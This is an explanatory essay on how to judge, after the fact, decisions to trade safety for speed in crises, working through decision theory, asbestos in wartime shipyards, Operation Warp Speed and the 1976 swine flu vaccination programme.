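# Did trading safety for speed in a crisis pay off? The historical cases and how to judge them

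## How to judge, after the event, a decision to trade safety for speed

To trade safety for speed is to accept more danger to people in order to have a technology sooner. Governments and firms have mostly made such trades under pressure from a war, an epidemic or a rival. During the Second World War, American yards built Liberty cargo ships faster than any peacetime shipbuilder had attempted, and some of the hulls broke in two. The Soviet Union rushed a plutonium plant into operation at Mayak, in the Urals, and contaminated the river below it. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed helped bring Covid-19 vaccines to the public within a year of the virus's discovery. People now cite these cases as precedents for or against haste in disputes about vaccines, weapons and artificial intelligence.

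"Did it pay off?" can mean either whether the people in charge chose sensibly, given what they could know, or whether things went well. The answers often differ, and much of the argument over the famous cases comes from people answering different questions.

### What haste puts at risk

Hurrying can put money, performance or people at risk. A firm that builds a factory before its product has passed its tests risks money, because the factory is useless if the product fails. A firm that freezes a design early risks performance, because an aircraft may fly slower than it should or a vaccine may protect less well. A decision trades safety for speed only if it endangers people, whether they build the thing, use it or live near it.

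Operation Warp Speed illustrates the difference between risking money and risking an unsafe product. Its planners ran steps in parallel that companies normally take in sequence, and started industrial production well before the trials had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". If a candidate failed, the government would throw away the doses. HHS was describing its own programme, and the evidence may not support every detail, but the distinction is sound because a programme can look reckless from outside while risking only its budget.

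The categories overlap, however. An engine failure that only costs money on a test bench can kill the crew over the sea. A government with enough money can also sometimes save the months it wants by paying for parallel work instead of accepting more danger.

### Judging by what was known and judging by result

A medical case from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) shows the difference between the two ways of judging. A 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of a heart condition, and his life expectancy is 65. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to those who survive surgery, the operation gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. His physician operates, and the man dies during surgery.

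The decision was a disaster judged by its result (*ex post*) but right given the evidence and odds available at the time (*ex ante*), so the physician should make the same choice for the next patient with the same odds. Baron and Hershey, judgment researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet whose quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". In their experiments, most people accepted this principle when asked but still marked the physician down for the bad result.

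Crossing the quality of the decision with the quality of the result gives four combinations. Mark Otto, a retired US government statistician, supplies names for them, partly from poker, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine. Applied to a hurried programme, they look like this:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
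| **Sound decision on what was known** | Deserved win: the odds favoured haste, and the technology came early without serious harm | Bad beat: the odds favoured haste, and the unlikely accident happened |
| **Unsound decision on what was known** | Dumb luck: the odds were against haste, and nothing went wrong | Just deserts: the odds were against haste, and the likely accident happened |

Otto worries most about dumb luck, because people repeat mistakes that turn out well. Near misses, events that could have been disasters but were not, are often dumb luck. He recommends auditing good outcomes in the same way as bad ones, and keeping a log of what one knew and when. For a decision made eighty years ago, the closest substitute for such a log is the paperwork from before the outcome, including minutes, risk estimates, and especially the objections of those who lost the argument.

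Results still give some evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey allow them as indirect evidence when the judge lacks facts that the decision-maker had. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost may reasonably suspect a bad decision to launch, and should suspect it more strongly if the officials had reasons to hide what they knew. This indirect evidence matters less as archives reveal what the officials knew. Results also count within a series of similar decisions, because officials who take the same shortcut twenty times learn something about its risk. The first accident may be bad luck, but an official who has not revised the odds by the third is making a worse decision than before, because the evidence is now better.

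### Six questions to put to each case

The following questions cover what a verdict needs.

1. What was the emergency? The answer should give the evidence at the time that the danger was real, and how strong it was. A false race, a hurried programme justified by a rival that was not in fact competing or was far behind, fails here.
2. What did the decision-makers cut or skip? Overlapping two tests is a different act from cancelling one.
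3. How much sooner did the thing arrive? The time gained is the lead over the safer course after subtracting any delays that accidents caused.
4. What was that time worth? Three months before the peak of an epidemic may be worth many lives, and the same three months after it very few.
5. What harm followed, to whom, and when?
6. Would the safer course have been affordable, in money, labour and materials as well as in time?

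The first question needs particular care where there is a rival, because the belief that one is losing seems to change behaviour by itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which matched pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe moves. Unsafe moves paid more immediately and brought faster progress, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe moves more often. Players in a laboratory game risk little, so the size of the effect among generals or ministers can't be inferred from this result, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence behind any claim that a rival was ahead.

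### Two formulas

The first formula weighs the benefit of haste against its harm:

expected benefit = *p* × *V*

Trading safety for speed is worth doing, given what was known at the time, when *p* × *V* is greater than *H*. Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *V* is the value of arriving earlier if it is, and *H* is the extra harm expected from hurrying instead of taking the safer course. If arriving early would save a hundred times as many lives when the danger is real as hurrying is expected to take, the trade breaks even at a 1% chance that the danger is real.

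So a government can be right to hurry against a danger that never comes. But the formula is easy to abuse, because anyone who claims a large enough *V* can justify almost any *H*, and in a crisis the person estimating *V* often wants to go ahead. The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. The heart patient stood to gain from the risk he ran, but a village downstream of a weapons plant may get little from the weapon and most of the danger.

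The second formula concerns time alone. A shortcut that causes an accident can cost more time than it saved, so

net time gained = *s* − *qD*

where *s* is the time that the shortcut saves, *q* the chance that it causes a serious accident, and *D* the delay which that accident brings. Strictly, *q* is the added chance, since the safer course can have accidents too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a set of tests saves 6 months and that a serious accident would halt the programme for 20. With a 10% chance of an accident, the shortcut saves 6 − 2 = 4 months on average. At 30% it saves nothing, because 0.3 × 20 is 6, and at 50% it loses 4 months on average. This calculation leaves out deaths, so even a manager who cared only about the delivery date should refuse the shortcut once *q*, the chance of an accident, passes 30%. The delays that followed accidents in spaceflight can be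 compared with this invented one.

At *q* = 40% the shortcut is a bad bet, delaying a programme by 2 months on average. Yet six in ten programmes that take it finish 6 months early with no accident, while the other four finish 14 months late. Someone who looks at a single historical case will therefore more often than not see one where the shortcut succeeded. The average is also the wrong measure when only a deadline counts. A commander who needs a weapon before an invasion might rationally accept a 40% chance of being very late if the safer course is certain to miss the date.

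Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, derived a comparable threshold for an imagined race between AI developers. In their model, a developer who ignores safety moves *s* times as fast, but a setback wipes out everything that developer has earned instead of delaying it. In a short race for a very large prize, the developers as a group do better by all staying safe when the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% at *s* = 1.5. Below that threshold, the gain from earning *s* times as fast outweighs the risk of losing everything. Unlike the formula *s* − *qD*, this model includes competitors. When the chance of a setback is between 33% and about 78%, developers who copy whoever is doing best still end up ignoring safety, although all would be better off staying safe. The model uses no historical data, and its setbacks are harsher than most real ones, but it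 gives a reason why a shortcut that loses on average can still spread.

### The missing comparison

Every term in these sums depends on what would probably have happened if decision-makers had taken the slower or safer course. This is the hardest thing to estimate because, unlike the accident, the delivery date and the death toll, it left no records. Reconstructing it means guessing how the enemy, the disease, the engineers and the public would have behaved.

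Covid-19 vaccination is one of the best-documented cases. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 when the model was fitted to officially reported Covid-19 deaths, and 19.8 million when it was fitted to excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year. Both estimates assume that the virus would have kept spreading at the same underlying rate without vaccines. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for how governments and people would have responded or how the virus would have evolved, because, they explain, nobody could predict it. Frightened people would probably have stayed at home more, which would lower the estimates.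 New variants could have raised or lowered them.

Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* summarises a later Stanford University study, which estimated 2.5 million deaths averted, with a range from 1.4 to 4.0 million. Its central figure is roughly an eighth of the highest estimate, though it covers a longer period. Both studies found that vaccination saved lives on a vast scale, but their estimates differ too much to support a precise figure for what a month was worth. Both also compare vaccines with no vaccines, whereas judging the decision to hurry means comparing vaccines in December 2020 with vaccines some months later. That requires further guesses about how long the ordinary course would have taken and how many people would have died in the gap.

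### Costs that arrive late

The date of the verdict matters too, because harm can take decades to appear. The Second World War accelerated the use of asbestos to insulate American warships. Philip Drinker, a health consultant to the US Maritime Commission, defended the pressure to build: "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime". *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) describes a wartime medical survey of four naval shipyards, which found three cases of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, among the men who covered pipes. All three had worked in dust above the recommended limit, and the surveyors concluded that pipe covering was safe below it. But most of the workers they examined had been exposed for less than five years.

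Anyone judging the decision in 1945 would have weighed the ships built against three men sick from asbestos, because the rest of the harm appeared later. Wilhelm Hueper, a government cancer researcher, reported that lung cancer in people with asbestosis usually appeared 14 to 20 years after first exposure. In 1980, Lemen told Congress that an estimated 4.5 million people had worked in wartime shipyards. He said several studies of people who built, maintained and repaired ships had each found an excess of asbestos disease, including lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen (testimony reprinted in Lemen and Landrigan, 2021, *Sailors and the Risk of Asbestos-Related Cancer*).

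The testimony does not separate wartime exposure from the decades of peacetime work that followed, and the yards would have used asbestos without a war. How many of those deaths were caused by the wartime rush is therefore another unsettled counterfactual question. The survey's reassurance, however, was weak even by what was known at the time. A 1935 study of American asbestos textile workers had found changes in the lung X-rays of 87% of those with more than 15 years in the industry, so an official reading it in 1943 had reason to expect that recent recruits would look healthy even if the dust was harming them. There is also some evidence on whether the safer course was practical. In 1941 the New York Naval Yard's pipe shop was already using respirators, exhaust ventilation and wetting to keep the dust down. A survey there found no asbestos disease, but it too could have been too early to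 detect slow-developing disease.

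## Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to develop a Covid-19 vaccine and deliver 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, directed the science, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

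D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the programme cut a typical ten-year process to ten months. This greatly overstates the time gained, because nobody proposed taking ten years over this vaccine. Pfizer and Moderna started from a decade of publicly funded research on coronaviruses and on mRNA, a technology that gives cells temporary instructions to make a viral protein, and other governments were hurrying too. The realistic safer course would have delivered a vaccine some months later, though the number of months is disputed.

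### Where the time came from

A developer normally tests a vaccine in animals, then in a few dozen people (phase 1), then in hundreds (phase 2), then in many thousands, some of whom receive a placebo (phase 3). It builds up large-scale production last. Firms take these steps in sequence largely because a failure at one step wastes any money already spent on the next. Operation Warp Speed paid firms to start later steps before earlier ones had finished.

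According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, developers followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping trial phases with each other and with animal studies. The FDA reviewed data as they came in. In one case it turned a letter into formal guidance in two weeks, which D'Souza and colleagues say usually takes a year. The overlap shifted some risk onto the volunteers, who took a vaccine before all the animal and early human results were in.

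The large size of the phase 3 trials also saved time. A vaccine trial can measure efficacy once enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer's trial reached 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, for an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If people catch the disease at a steady rate, twice as many participants produce 170 cases in half the time. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, so the money they spent on enrolment gave them both earlier results and more safety data.

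Manufacturing vaccines before the trial results were in was the most expensive shortcut. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its value with a simple example. Suppose the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month and a firm needs three months to build its production lines. If it builds them during the trial instead of afterwards, everyone is vaccinated three months earlier, which is worth $3 trillion. The paper's more detailed model gives the same figure.

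D'Souza and colleagues put the gain to the United States alone from getting the vaccine three months earlier at $390 billion, using estimates by Ahuja, Athey and Kominers (2021). The official budget was $18 billion, though some officials have put the spending at $26 billion to $30 billion. On these figures, the programme was worth its cost if it had at least a 5% chance of bringing the vaccine forward by three months, or 8% at the highest estimate of spending. The gain is a modelled figure, but it could be wrong by a lot without changing whether the programme was worth its cost.

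### Why six candidates on three technologies

The programme could still have spent the money on vaccines that all failed. Slaoui and Hepburn's *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020) set out a plan to reduce that risk by backing eight candidates, two on each of four technologies, or platforms. The programme ended with six on three platforms: mRNA (Moderna and Pfizer), a harmless virus that carries a gene into cells (Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca), and purified viral protein (Novavax and Sanofi with GlaxoSmithKline).

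The reason for spreading the bets is that candidates on the same platform tend to fail together. In the model that Ahuja and colleagues built from published estimates and talks with experts, as things stood in August 2020, a candidate has to clear four hurdles. There is a 10% chance that no vaccine works against Covid-19. There is a 20% chance that a given platform fails, which rises to 40% for mRNA because no licensed vaccine had used it. The particular variety within the platform fails with a chance of 20%, and a candidate already in phase 3 fails for reasons of its own with a chance of 50%. A phase 3 vaccine made from inactivated virus, an old and proven method, therefore succeeds with a probability of

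0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8%

and the best mRNA candidate with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 21.6%.

The four candidates with the best individual odds were three inactivated-virus vaccines and one viral-vector vaccine, the kind that uses a carrier virus. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3%. But the three inactivated vaccines share two of their hurdles. Provided that some vaccine can work at all, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.56, and the chance for the viral vector is 0.32. The true figure for the four is

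0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.32)] = 63.1%

Now swap one of the inactivated vaccines for the mRNA candidate. The two remaining inactivated vaccines have a 0.48 chance of at least one success, and the mRNA candidate has 0.24, so

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.48)(1 − 0.32)(1 − 0.24)] = 65.8%

The new candidate improves the portfolio more than a third inactivated vaccine would, even though it is less likely to succeed on its own. A third inactivated vaccine helps only if the platform works and the first two have failed for reasons of their own. A gain of 2.7 percentage points is worth billions when a success is worth hundreds of billions. Because there is a 10% chance that no vaccine can work, the chance of at least one success stays below 90% however many candidates a government buys. The best twenty candidates together reach 87.3%.

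The same inputs give a rough estimate of the programme's own odds. With two mRNA candidates and one viral vector vaccine in phase 3, and the other viral vector and both protein vaccines in phase 2, the chance of at least one success is a little under 70%. That is somewhat too high, because not all six had got that far by August 2020. An earlier simulation, which Applied Clinical Trials (2020) published in April 2020 with a warning that its inputs were crude, gave about a 40% chance that no vaccine would win approval within 18 months and a 93% chance that no more than two would. Based on what people knew at the time, the programme had a fair chance of failing to produce a vaccine.

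In fact four of the six won authorisation in the United States and a fifth did in the European Union. Athey and colleagues allow that their odds may have been too pessimistic, or that officials may have had inside information about which candidates were strong. The odds may also have been about right and the programme lucky. The result can't settle this, because candidates can succeed together as well as fail together. If the virus happens to be an easy target, most of them will work, so four successes are weaker evidence of skill than four independent ones would be.

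The economists mainly criticise the programme for being too small. They calculated that the United States should have funded 27 vaccine candidates at an expected cost of $55.5 billion, about three times the official budget, for an expected benefit of $301.7 billion. They also found that spending half of the recommended amount would have kept 91% of the net gain. They concede that their recommended portfolio was too large if they underrated the leading candidates.

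### What the trials could and could not detect

Shortly before the vaccines were authorised, Slaoui compared the work to driving a racing car, which he said meant "understanding the safety limits of how fast we can go". *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, a Defense Department article by Simunaci, reports his claim that the programme had separated the steps it could speed up from those it should not. He had an interest in making this claim, but it can be checked against the safety evidence the FDA had when it decided.

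In October 2020 the FDA asked vaccine developers to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose, because serious reactions to earlier vaccines had mostly appeared within about six weeks. This delayed the vaccine a little. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The FDA chose the slower course despite pressure from the White House, which wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November.

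The number of people vaccinated and the length of follow-up limit which reactions such a trial can detect. If a reaction does not occur in any of *n* vaccinated people, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Pfizer's trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, so it could rule out unobserved reactions more common than about 1 in 7,000, or roughly 140 per million. It could not rule out rarer ones, and reactions that also occur without vaccination are even harder to detect.

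The trial's safety data were good enough for a decision about older people. Covid-19 killed about 200,000 Americans, most of them elderly, in the first quarter of 2021, or about 600 per million people in the country. Even if the vaccine had caused serious reactions at the highest rate consistent with the trial data, and all of them had been fatal, an older person would have been safer taking it. For a healthy twenty-year-old, the risks of taking and refusing the vaccine would have been much closer under the same assumptions.

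The rare harms that emerged later fell mostly on the young. In mid-2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported about 41 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, per million second doses of mRNA vaccine among males aged 12 to 29. A trial with 2,000 such males vaccinated would have had about an 8% chance of including at least one case. Most patients recovered quickly. The CDC estimated that a million second doses in this group would prevent 560 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from Covid-19 over four months, and it kept recommending the vaccine. Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to men under 30. Critics objected that the CDC's estimate did not separate out young men who had already recovered from Covid-19 and so had less to gain from vaccination.

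Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a rarer and more dangerous reaction, clotting combined with a shortage of platelets. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing its use after six women aged 18 to 48 developed the reaction, among about 6.8 million doses given. They lifted the pause ten days later, but in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another. By then it had confirmed 60 cases, or about 3 per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people had about a 7% chance of including a case. Johnson & Johnson's trial did include one, a 25-year-old man with a clot in the brain. The company paused the trial in October 2020 and resumed it when investigators found no clear link to the vaccine, since a single case could have been chance.

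A slower programme with trials of the same size would probably have missed both reactions. They typically appear within days or weeks of a dose, so the two-month window was long enough, but the trials had too few people. Finding a reaction of 3 per million takes a million or more vaccinations, so it is normally found after approval, as happened in the swine flu campaign of 1976. Tens of millions of people had taken the vaccines by the time the warnings came. A gradual rollout would have exposed fewer people to the reactions, but it would also have left more people unprotected during the worst winter of the epidemic.

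Speed did reduce the long-term evidence. After authorisation, the companies offered the vaccine to participants who had received the placebo, because leaving them unprotected was hard to defend. Within months, this ended the clean comparison between the two groups. Researchers had to use a weaker method to study fading protection and effects that took longer to appear, comparing people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not.

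### Contamination and late doses

Manufacturing at financial risk can also endanger people if the factory's quality checks fail. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor to the US government, contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which the plant was making at the same time. Quality tests caught the contamination before any of the batch went into vials. The company discarded up to 15 million doses' worth, and production stopped from April until late July. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from the plant had gone to waste.

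Nobody is known to have been harmed, so the damage was to the budget and the schedule. But it was a near miss, because only inspection protected the public from a hurried factory's mistakes. It also fits the second formula, in which an accident uses up the time a shortcut saved. The plant lost more than three months. That delay mattered little to Americans, who had plenty of mRNA vaccine by that summer, and more to countries still waiting for doses.

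The mRNA vaccines were also late, though for more ordinary reasons. At the launch Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury, a trade publication, judged about ten times too high. According to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall*, Pfizer's contract projected 40 million doses by the end of the year. The company raised its forecast to 50 million in late summer, had lowered it to 22 million by early December, and released 16 million. Slaoui called this normal for a new vaccine, and Pfizer attributed it to the raw-material supply chain and a later-than-planned trial result.

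Officials also learned of the shortfall late, though how late is disputed. Paul Mango, deputy chief of staff at the health department, told NPR that "the truth was being concealed from us", while Pfizer insisted that it had been fully open. The contract partly explains the delay. Pfizer had refused development money, and in July 2020 it agreed only to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised them. The government had people inside the other companies' factories, which it helped to equip and staff, but it had little right to check Pfizer's work.

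### What the earlier vaccines were worth

Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccines at Velocity*, estimated how many deaths the United States and Britain would have avoided if vaccination had started 30, 60 or 90 days sooner. They work for 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for trials in which volunteers are deliberately infected, and their paper had not been peer reviewed. They fitted an epidemic model to recorded deaths and vaccinations, then reran it with the vaccinations moved earlier. In the model, starting 30 days sooner would have saved 53,000 lives in the United States and 10,000 in Britain by 1 July 2021. Starting 90 days sooner would have saved 130,000 in the United States and 48,000 in Britain.

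These estimates are sensitive to the end date and the model's assumptions. If the count continues to 1 January 2022, the American range falls to between 45,000 and 65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lose protection earlier and some die in the next wave. Changing the assumed vaccine efficacy or duration of immunity often cut the benefit by a third or a half. The model leaves out any harm from approving a vaccine on weaker evidence. It also assumes that factories would have produced doses on the same schedule and that demand would have held up, though the analysis includes a test of lower demand.

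Even so, the estimate can be applied to the FDA's two-month rule. Pfizer applied 11 days after announcing its first result. If those days account for a proportional share of the 30-day figure, the wait led to roughly 19,000 American deaths. This is a crude upper figure, since the company may not have been ready to apply on the first day. The wait provided evidence that no common serious reaction appeared within two months, and it probably added some public confidence, which nobody has included in the model. People who think the FDA was too slow and people who think it was too hasty disagree mainly about how much that confidence mattered.

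Other studies instead estimate what vaccination achieved compared with no vaccination. Gupta and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2021) compared US states that vaccinated at different speeds and estimated that the campaign had averted up to 140,000 deaths by early May 2021. Steele and colleagues (2022), whose figure D'Souza and colleagues use, estimated 235,000 deaths averted in the first ten months. The global studies by Watson and colleagues and by Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford also make this comparison.

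| Study | Place and period | What it compares | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Więcek and colleagues | US, to 1 July 2021 | Vaccines 30 to 90 days earlier, against the actual dates | 53,000 to 130,000 |
| Więcek and colleagues | UK, to 1 July 2021 | The same | 10,000 to 48,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | US, to early May 2021 | Actual vaccination, against none | up to 140,000 |
| Steele and colleagues | US, first ten months | Actual vaccination, against none | 235,000 |
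| Watson and colleagues | World, first year | Actual vaccination, against none | 14.4 to 19.8 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | World, 2020 to 2024 | Actual vaccination, against none | 2.5 million (1.4 to 4.0) |

The gap between the last two comes mostly from what each study assumes about a world without vaccines. Watson and colleagues simulate an epidemic that keeps spreading, so their estimate includes deaths avoided because vaccination prevented onward infections. Ioannidis and colleagues instead multiply the number of people vaccinated by the risk of dying from an infection at each age and by the protection the vaccine gave. They also use lower death risks, especially after the milder Omicron variant took over. US estimates differ in the same way. Steele and colleagues counted only deaths prevented among the vaccinated and estimated 235,000 over ten months, while the Watson model,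 as Więcek and colleagues report it, gives up to 2 million for the first year. The high estimates ignore the precautions people would have taken in a worse epidemic, and the low ones leave out people protected by others' vaccinations.

None of these comparisons isolates what Operation Warp Speed added, because vaccines would have arrived without it, only later and in smaller numbers. Pfizer's vaccine is hard to credit to the programme because the company took no American development money, although its German partner BioNTech had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government. An assured $1.95 billion sale may have encouraged Pfizer to scale up, but its trial would probably have finished at about the same time without it. The programme deserves more credit for Moderna's vaccine, because Moderna was a small company that had never brought a product to market and would have struggled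 to raise the money for a 30,000-person trial and mass production in a few months.

It is fairly clear that a modest lead mattered a lot that winter, because American deaths peaked in January 2021. The model run with earlier vaccines suggests that each month gained would have saved tens of thousands of lives, and a month's delay from the actual dates would have pushed the campaign further behind the peak. So if the programme brought either mRNA vaccine forward by a month, it repaid its $18 billion budget, which equals the value of about 1,600 lives at the official US figure of $11.3 million for a life saved.

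### The critics, and the verdict in 2026

The critics' case is strongest on how the government spent the money. The programme sent more than $6 billion through an intermediary, Advanced Technology International, whose contracts could carry fewer of the standard protections for taxpayers. NPR found that Pfizer's contract left the government with little leverage when deliveries slipped. Even D'Souza and colleagues, who admire the programme, accept that it spent with fewer of the usual checks against waste, fraud and abuse. They think this is tolerable in an emergency, when failing to get a vaccine costs far more than overpaying for one. The argument is sound for a pandemic that costs the country billions a day, but it would excuse almost any contract, and the Emergent plant shows the harm weak supervision can do.

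The effect on public trust is harder to judge. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably take a vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in November. These figures suggest that reluctance was not low and steady that autumn, as Więcek and colleagues treat it. The programme's name and the president's talk of a vaccine before the election plausibly contributed to the fall, though no study can separate their effect from that of other events that summer. If the appearance of haste put people off vaccination, it led to deaths even where the haste itself had endangered no one.

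Supporters across the political spectrum have since treated the programme as a model. The American Affairs essay *Inside Operation Warp Speed* calls it a triumph of both public health and industrial policy, and others have proposed similar programmes for Alzheimer's disease, carbon removal and artificial intelligence. Opinion within the US government has become less settled. In August 2025 the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. On 2 September President Trump, who had launched the programme, publicly asked the drug companies for data showing that its vaccines worked.

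In *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed*, National Academy of Medicine president Victor Dzau cited a 2024 analysis of 50 studies in which the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were 84 to 86% effective at keeping adults out of hospital, with later protection of 50 to 80% depending on the season and the population. The programme's political standing in 2026 therefore has little to do with its results, since the same administration that can claim credit for the vaccines has been cutting back the mRNA technology behind the first two.

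## The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

In 1976 the US government rushed to vaccinate people against an epidemic that never came, whereas Operation Warp Speed responded to one that was already under way. Between October and December the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of influenza that had sickened about a dozen soldiers at one army camp. It stopped because the vaccine appeared to cause a paralysing illness.

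### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus from him and three other recruits as swine flu, which normally infects pigs. Blood tests later suggested that at least 200 recruits, and perhaps 500, had caught it, so the virus could pass between people. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it, and scientists believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans.

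Other evidence was reassuring. Richard Krause, who had just become head of the government's infectious disease institute, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that doctors reported mild illness apart from one or two deaths. An ordinary strain, A/Victoria, soon displaced the new one at the camp. Investigators found no other outbreak among people in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad.

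In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what happened next from official files and interviews with participants. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, had asked them for lessons for the future. On 10 March, the committee that advised the CDC on vaccines agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued over a figure. They also had a deadline, because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next season's supply, and usually then slaughtered the roosters that fertilised the eggs. After that, manufacturers could not start again for several months (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

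Three days after the meeting, David Sencer, the CDC's director, sent his superiors a memo recommending that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and inoculate 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He called the choice "go or no go". The warning grew stronger as it moved up through the government. Sencer had written of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

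On 24 March President Ford asked a group of experts, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines, for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and all of them raised their hands. Several thought he had already decided, though Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that he wanted their views. One expert later regretted not having told him to hold off vaccinating until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for enough money to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

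### The case for a stockpile

Russell Alexander, a public health specialist at the University of Washington, had been the main doubter at the meeting on 10 March. He wanted the government to make the vaccine and store it unless swine flu reappeared. He also asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the doses instead if the disease failed to spread. A *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered. Officials left Alexander off the list for Ford's meeting.

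Sencer's staff had practical objections. A vaccine takes about two weeks to produce immunity, while infection causes illness within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics could respond. Blame was also a concern, and one official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

By June, Sabin had moved to a view like Alexander's. No swine flu had appeared anywhere, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. The first trials had also failed to find a single dose that protected children without giving many of them sore arms or fever. Children had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics, so a campaign without them would do less to stop a new one. Sabin proposed training volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two.

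The CDC replied that most campaigns would take two to three months, and that a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg found the CDC's staff study weak because it assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and left out the option of training a reserve workforce in advance. Some sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Neither estimate was tested, because the virus never returned.

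### Liability, vaccination and the halt

The programme then ran into trouble with insurance. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to a child who caught polio after vaccination, ruling that the manufacturer had not given an adequate warning. With 200 million doses planned, insurers worried less about the awards than about the cost of defending huge numbers of claims, including baseless ones. In late June they refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to bottle it, leaving about 100 million doses in vats.

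Congress had little sympathy for the vaccine manufacturers or their insurers until early August, when an unknown disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was a suspected cause for four days, until laboratory tests ruled it out on 5 August. Congress still passed the liability bill, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Under the new law, people who said the vaccine had injured them had to claim against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from a manufacturer at fault. The insurers collected $8.5 million in premiums for covering the remaining risk.

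They refused mainly because they were worried about legal costs they could not calculate, so their refusal is little evidence about the vaccine's safety. Sencer and Millar, who ran the CDC and its vaccination programme respectively, believe that the public nevertheless took it as a sign that something was wrong. The dispute also used up much of the time that the March decision was meant to gain. Officials had hoped to start vaccinating in July but started on 1 October.

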